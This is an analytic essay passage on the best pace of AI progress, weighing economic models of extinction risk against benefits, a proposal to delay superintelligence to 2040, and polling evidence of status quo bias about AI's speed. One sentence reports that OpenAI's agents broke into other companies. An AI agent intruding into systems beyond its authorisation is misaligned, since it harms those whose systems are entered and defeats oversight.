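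Toby Ord has questioned the broader idea that humanity gains by bringing all progress forward. Suppose people will survive until a natural disaster on a fixed date in the distant future. If they reach every stage of progress a year earlier, they get an extra year at the most advanced stage, when life is presumably at its best. But if their own technology will destroy them, that end also comes a year earlier, so they gain nothing and lose a year of life as it is now. Ord concludes that nobody can tell whether advancing progress is good in the long run without knowing whether it also advances humanity's end. An accelerationist who cares about future generations therefore needs a reason to think that faster AI would not simply bring a disaster closer.

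### Wealth, growth and learning

Bostrom summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

In a simple version of Jones's model, the best time to switch off an AI depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people grow richer. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow at 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for longer is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, because 10% growth then outweighs a 1% risk of death. Suppose a year of life is worth six years' consumption today. This figure rises as people grow richer, because extra purchases matter less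 to them and staying alive matters more. If each doubling of wealth brings the same gain in happiness, the figure reaches ten after 40 years, which is when the AI should be switched off. People would then be 55 times as rich if they survived, but there is a 33% chance that everyone would have died. If each doubling brings half the gain of the one before, the AI should be switched off after only four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4%.

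Jones also found, in Bostrom's summary, that the planner should accept far more risk if the AI also lowers death rates. So models tend to favor haste when AI lengthens lives, and stopping early when it only increases wealth. This makes economic growth a weaker reason than medicine for wanting faster AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper, which Bostrom also describes, that faster growth could make humanity safer. Humanity may be in a dangerous period, advanced enough to build weapons that could end it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. Faster growth would shorten this period and could improve the chance of survival even if each year became riskier. In a made-up example, a century with a yearly extinction risk of 0.5% leaves a 61% chance of survival. If growth went twice as fast and the yearly risk rose to 0.8%, the dangerous period would last 50 years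 and the chance of survival would be 67%. But if the yearly risk rose to 1.2%, the chance would fall to 55%. Doubling the speed helps only if the yearly risk less than doubles, and with AI it may more than double.

In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about a new technology's dangers over time, and gradual adoption is best. If the damage a technology can do grows with its productivity, it may even be best to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Gans showed that such results depend on where the learning takes place.

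Suppose a new system has a 70% chance of being harmless, in which case using it gains 10 units a year, and a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case using it loses 30. Using it now loses 2 units a year on average. If a year of laboratory work would reveal which it is, people should wait a year and then use it only if it is harmless, for an average gain of 7 a year. But if the harm shows only in use, they should start immediately. They lose 2 units on average in the first year and gain 7 a year after that, because they can withdraw the system if it proves harmful. If they couldn't withdraw it, they would go on losing 2 a year, and it would be better never to start.

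Gans likewise found that the case for speed is stronger when people can reverse their decision. This favours releasing a chatbot early more than building a system that could escape human control. Advocates of pacing fear loss of control more than the harms of a chatbot, and learning by use is less suited to preventing it.

### A plan to wait until 2040

Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not intervene. The authors, who include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, want to slow the pace of research, make AI companies disclose more, and spread power over AI among more companies and countries, according to Axios.

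Kokotajlo gave his reasons in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He wants a verified deal between the United States and China to replace the race with about ten years of slower and more open development. That would allow time to solve alignment, share the benefits widely, and keep a small group from gaining too much power. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in the few years the race would allow. Even with the slowdown, he expects the economy might double every year. The world economy usually grows about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double, so his slower path would still bring far faster growth than today's.

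"We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, which reports that accelerationists have dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. A ten-year delay can be justified without that certainty. In the small model, with k at 0.1 and a death rate of 1%, ten years is the best wait if launching in 2030 would carry a 25% risk. With Bostrom's higher death rate and safety research cutting the risk by 10% a year, ten years is best if the risk would be about 53%. The group's own race scenario, which Gan's model also uses, had a 75% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the best waits under the two sets of assumptions are 21 and 13 years, respectively.

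These calculations treat waiting only as a way to make the technology safer. They leave out two of Kokotajlo's three reasons, sharing the benefits and preventing a concentration of power. A delay would be worth more than the models suggest if it also gave countries time to agree on who controls superintelligence, and less if governments used the time to build secret military programmes. Bostrom mentions this danger and adds that pausing too early might convince people that pausing is pointless.

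### When the expected date would be the best one

The small model can be turned round to ask what a defender of the default path would have to believe. Let p be the risk of launching superintelligence on the date when it would arrive by default. That date is the best one only if

p = m/(k + m),

which is 9.1% when k is 0.1 and m is 0.01. If p is 20%, the launch should come 7.9 years later. If p is 5%, it should come six years earlier, assuming that safety research would have reduced the risk at the same rate in those years. The default date is within a year of the best one only if p lies between 8.2% and 10%. The experts' estimates that Nate Soares described, which run from 2% to over 90%, are spread far wider than that.

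With Bostrom's formula and a 10% yearly fall in risk, p would have to be between about 17% and 21%. The two ranges don't overlap. Someone who puts the risk at 9% would be content with the default date if they used a death rate of 1%, but would think it seven years too late if they used Bostrom's.

These formulas don't include the present speed of AI progress, which matters only because it helps determine when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose that last year the default arrival date was exactly right, and the risk on arrival was 9.1%. If automated research then brings the date forward by three years while safety research continues at its old rate, the risk on arrival rises to 12.3% and the date is three years too early. Someone who was satisfied with the old date should now want AI to slow down, unless safety research has sped up too.

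## Is there status quo bias in opinions about AI's speed?

Few of the people who tell pollsters that AI is developing at "about the right" pace are likely to have worked out the best date for superintelligence. Some may have another good reason to prefer today's speed to a slightly higher or lower one. For those who don't, the reversal test gives grounds to suspect status quo bias. The suspicion is stronger if people show this bias in other choices and if opinions about AI follow the pattern it would produce.

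### Experiments on status quo bias

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) described the first experiments on the bias. In one, people imagined inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle and chose between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Others had the same choices but were told that much of the money was already in one of the four and that switching would cost next to nothing. An investment was much more popular when the money was already in it. The experimenters had chosen that investment, so the participants' own tastes can't explain the difference. The paper also reported a substantial bias in university teachers' own choices of health plans and retirement programmes.

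Bostrom and Ord also describe a study of Californian electricity customers that showed an even clearer pattern. One group of customers had much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price, and told each group which one it already had.

| Customers' existing service | Chose the high-reliability service | Chose the low-reliability service |
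|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Low reliability | 5.8% | 58.3% |

Customers were about ten times as likely to choose the reliable service if they already had it. But they hadn't been assigned to their service at random, so some of the gap may come from real differences between them. For example, a household used to power cuts may have bought a generator. Bostrom and Ord concede that other explanations are easy to find for any single study, but say that further experiments have ruled out many of them, including the cost of switching and the effort of thinking.

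In one experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About half should have preferred the other gift, but about 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord are cautious about calling this status quo bias, because the students may simply have grown fond of their gifts, which is not a mistake. Fondness for the current speed of AI progress would not justify favouring it, though, because the question is what would be good for everybody.

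The effect has held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the 1988 scenarios in preregistered experiments with 311 and then 316 Americans recruited online. It found strong support for the bias when people divided a budget, invested money or chose between college jobs, but not when they chose the colour of a car. The budget scenario is the closest to a public policy question. All of these were imaginary choices between a few fixed options, whereas the speed of AI keeps changing.

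### When losses count double

Status quo bias seems to come partly from loss aversion, the habit of giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the experimenters said the safe programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. Only 22% chose the same programme when the experimenters said that 400 people would die under it.

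Loss aversion could make someone reject both slower and faster AI progress. In the earlier example, going 10% faster gains 10 units of earlier benefits and loses 12 units of safety, while going 10% slower does the reverse. Slowing down is 2 units better than keeping the current speed. But to someone who counts losses double, slowing down looks 8 units worse than the current speed (12 − 2 × 10), and speeding up looks 14 units worse (10 − 2 × 12).

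More generally, let b be the benefit that a small speed-up would bring and h the harm it would add. A small slowdown would then lose b and avoid h. Someone who counts losses λ times as heavily as gains rejects both changes if

1/λ < h/b < λ.

Without loss aversion, λ is 1 and no ratio of harm to benefit meets this condition. If λ is 2, every ratio between a half and 2 meets it. Suppose again that AI's benefits rise in proportion to its speed and its harms with the square of the speed. Then h/b is the actual speed divided by the best speed, so a person with a λ of 2 will defend the current speed if it is between half and twice the best one. AI's speed has risen about fourfold since 2023, so if the best speed were half of today's, this person could have been content with the pace the whole time.

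Loss aversion also makes wording important. "A slowdown would cost lives" and "a speed-up would save lives" can describe the same patients, but people who hear only the first sentence will probably be more attached to today's speed.

### What AI researchers wanted in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic for humanity's future. They surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The answers to this question were:

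| Much slower | Somewhat slower | Current speed | Somewhat faster | Much faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 29.9% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 15.6% |

Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to worry about one company or country falling behind. The question was also about the speed itself, not a policy for reaching it, which leaves little room for objections about enforcement. The 26.9% who chose the current speed are therefore close to the people the reversal test is meant for.

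The 26.9% who chose "current speed" are evidence of status quo bias only if that share is larger than one would expect without bias. If respondents had picked at random, each answer would have received 20%. "Somewhat slower" was more popular than "current speed", and both shares are far below the 60% of electricity customers who stayed with what they had. The survey also didn't define "current speed". Suppose that unbiased researchers' preferred speeds were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from a quarter of the present speed to four times it, like the possible best speeds in the earlier made-up example. About 7% of them would then prefer a speed within 10% of the present one, so 26.9% would be nearly four times the expected share. But if respondents took "current speed" to cover anything up to about 36% slower or faster, 26.9% is what one would expect without bias.

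Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. In the 2025 journal version, Grace and colleagues report that they looked for signs that the respondents were unusual and found nothing that would affect the results much. They also found that few respondents were specialists in the question, with only 10.3% saying they had thought extensively about the social impacts of AI smarter than people.

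Wording mattered a lot elsewhere in the survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others how likely this was by given years. The typical forecast was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) say they think the survey's framing undermines its findings, partly because it treats researchers as if they had special insight into the future. This criticism applies less to the question about speed, which was about what respondents wanted, not what they predicted.

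The survey's age is a bigger problem. Respondents answered in October 2023, when AI was advancing at roughly a quarter of today's speed. Their answers were about the five years until October 2028. The 61.6% who chose the speed of that time or a slower one should now think that AI is going too fast, unless they have changed their minds about the best speed. Many of those who wanted "somewhat faster" progress should think so too, since AI is now advancing about four times as fast.

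Newer studies of researchers have focused on risks. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Someone could share this concern and still think the current speed of AI progress is right, as long as it doesn't increase.

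### What the public thinks

Several American polls on AI's speed offer "about right" or something like it as an answer. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports the earliest figures, from AIMS, a survey of attitudes to AI that questioned 1,099 adults in June and July 2023. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. Fox News asked registered voters in early 2026 about the use of AI, not its development. YouGov (2026) asked in late May, and AP-NORC in September.

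| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, mid-2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News, early 2026 | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | about 4% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Most Americans pass the reversal test because they think slower AI progress would be better. Only those who call the pace about right, roughly 30% of the public at most, could be biased toward today's speed.

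The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast rose by about 15 percentage points between 2023 and 2026, while AI's speed roughly quadrupled. People who only wanted to keep things as they were would have accepted each new speed, so at least some Americans must have had a firmer idea of what was too fast. General concern about AI has also grown. Fox News has asked voters the same question repeatedly and found that 56% were concerned in 2023, 63% in December 2025 and 66% a little later.

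But the people who still say "about right" are harder to explain. If everyone had kept the same best speed in mind since 2023, most of those who found the pace fine then should have moved to "too fast" by now, and only the 2.5% who had found it too slow and some of the 19% who weren't sure could have replaced them. Instead, between 19% and 30% still say the pace is about right. Some of them may have a very wide range of speeds in mind, or be judging how fast AI is spreading. The rest must have raised their idea of the best speed as the actual speed rose. They could have learned something that justified this, for example that AI had done less harm than they feared. If they didn't, the change is what we would expect from status quo bias.

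The comparison is rough because the pollsters asked different questions. YouGov, using similar wording both times, found 71% saying "too fast" in early May 2026 and 65% three weeks later. In 2023, 49% told AIMS that AI was developing too fast, while 72% told the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute that they preferred to slow it down, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Differences of this size could hide a real change in opinion over a few months. The 2026 results show no clear trend, even though OpenAI's agents broke into other companies and several industry leaders called for a slowdown between the YouGov and AP-NORC polls.

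Politics also affects the answers. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. In the YouGov poll, taken before the pace of AI was so openly disputed, the gap was only 5 points. Republicans may have become more content with the pace because President Trump opposes slowing down. An opinion adopted for that reason is poorly founded, but not because of status quo bias.

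People who find AI too fast could also be biased towards a status quo that no longer exists. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that 51% of Americans in the May YouGov poll said AI was developing faster than they expected, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a slight majority saying the same in March. Some of them may object to the pace mainly because they were used to a slower one. But it is also reasonable to think AI is going too fast because courts and regulators can't keep up. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that only 5% of the foreign policy experts surveyed expect such institutions to do so.

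### Why a crowded middle proves little

When people choose from a list, they tend to avoid the ends, so some choose the middle answer whatever it is. In surveys about AI's speed, the middle answer is always the present speed, so nobody can tell from the results whether people chose it because it was the present speed or because it was in the middle. Only 20.4% of the researchers chose "much slower" or "much faster". In 2023, similar shares of the public (30%) and the researchers (26.9%) chose the middle answer, although nearly all the rest of the public wanted AI to go slower and the rest of the researchers were evenly divided between slower and faster. The form of the question may explain why the shares were similar.

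Some people also choose "about right" because they don't know. In the Pew survey, 16% said they weren't sure, whereas almost everybody in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. The two polls found nearly the same share saying "too fast", but AP-NORC found 8 points more for "about right" and 6 points more for "too slow". If the polls were otherwise alike, up to 8 of AP-NORC's 27 points for "about right" would come from people who would have said they were unsure if given the option. Uncertainty can also be a good reason to prefer the present speed, if a person's estimate of the best speed centres on it.

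Other polls give people no middle answer. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted them to develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. Balara (2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development. The Axios poll's slow share is 13 points higher than AP-NORC's, and its fast share is 15 points higher. People who call the pace about right might therefore split almost evenly if they had to choose, but the two polls' questions are too different to establish this. A pollster could find out by asking everyone who says "about right" whether a slightly slower pace would be better or worse, and then asking the same about a slightly faster one.

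Even if no one told pollsters that AI's current pace was about right, people could still have status quo bias, because they can also be attached to doing nothing. Bostrom and Ord note that omission bias, the preference for a harm from inaction over a smaller harm from action, may account for some of the results that psychologists have attributed to status quo bias. Someone could say that AI is moving too fast and still oppose every measure to slow it down, only because each measure would be an action. A poll that asked only about pace would not detect this.

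### Progress bias

Among the researchers, more than three times as many wanted "much faster" progress as "much slower". Hofmann uses the term "progress bias" for whatever makes people more optimistic about science and technology than the evidence justifies, and people who chose AI as a career might be expected to have it. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 researchers' answers from mid-2024 and found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey the year before. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. These gaps don't show who is biased, since researchers know more about what AI can do and also have more to gain from it.

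O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 51% of the researchers thought human-level AI was inevitable, and that those who did were much more likely to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Thinking human-level AI is inevitable is not in itself a reason to want it sooner, but these researchers may also expect more good to come of it, which would be a reason.

People who simply want more speed pass the ordinary reversal test, so detecting progress bias takes other questions. One option, different from Hofmann's proposed test, is to ask them at what speed they would want progress to stop accelerating. They then have to explain why the added danger would start to outweigh the added benefit at that speed or, if they say no speed would be too high, why it never would. If AI reaches the speed they named and they then name a higher one, without having learned anything in between,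 they probably like acceleration for its own sake.

Another check is whether the person cares about the benefits they mention. Someone who wants faster AI for the sake of patients should be just as pleased if ordinary laboratories with bigger budgets produced the same cures equally soon. If they would lose interest in that case, helping patients is not their main reason for wanting faster AI.

The same questions work in reverse for people who want AI to progress more slowly. Nearly half of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast in 2023. Someone who has said so ever since may believe that the best speed is less than a quarter of today's, or may dislike new technology and find any speed too fast. One can tell which by asking them what speed would be right.

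### An experiment on preferred speeds

Researchers could test whether people prefer whatever speed is current by telling randomly assigned groups that different speeds are current. Participants would imagine a world like ours and choose from a list of speeds, for example that the length of task AI can finish doubles every 12, 6, 4 or 3 months. A neutral group would see only the list, and each of the other groups would see a different speed labeled "current". This copies the design of the investment experiment. Because the label would sometimes be at the end of the list, researchers could distinguish a preference for the current speed from a preference for the middle option.

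Labeling a speed as current might also give people real information. They may reason that if AI is already advancing at that speed and nothing terrible has happened, the speed can't be too dangerous. The researchers could reduce this problem by telling participants that the current speed was chosen by lottery and that the imaginary world had only just reached it.

If the label raised a speed's share from 20% to 27%, the researchers would need about 570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A few dozen people in each group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one among electricity customers.

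Participants could also name any speed they prefer, which would show status quo bias and progress bias in the same experiment. The table gives made-up answers for four kinds of people.

| Current speed in the imaginary world | Attached to the present | Always wants more | Always wants less | Has a fixed view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2.7 | 2 |

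An ordinary poll taken when the speed was 2 would count both the person with a fixed view and the person attached to the present as "about right". Real groups would probably fall between the two. If a group preferred a speed of 1.8 on average when the current speed was 1, and 2.4 when it was 2, its preferred speed would have risen by a third while the current speed doubled. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 40% of the way from a fixed view to complete attachment to the present.

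Nobody seems to have published such an experiment about AI. Grace and colleagues used the closest method, giving random groups different versions of their forecasting questions, but their question about the best speed named only one current speed. The nearest substitute is the real rise in speed since 2023. The share of Americans who found the pace about right fell over that period, but by much less than it would have if their views on the right speed had stayed fixed. People also learned a lot about AI in those three years, so only a randomised experiment could show how much of their change of mind was due to status quo bias.
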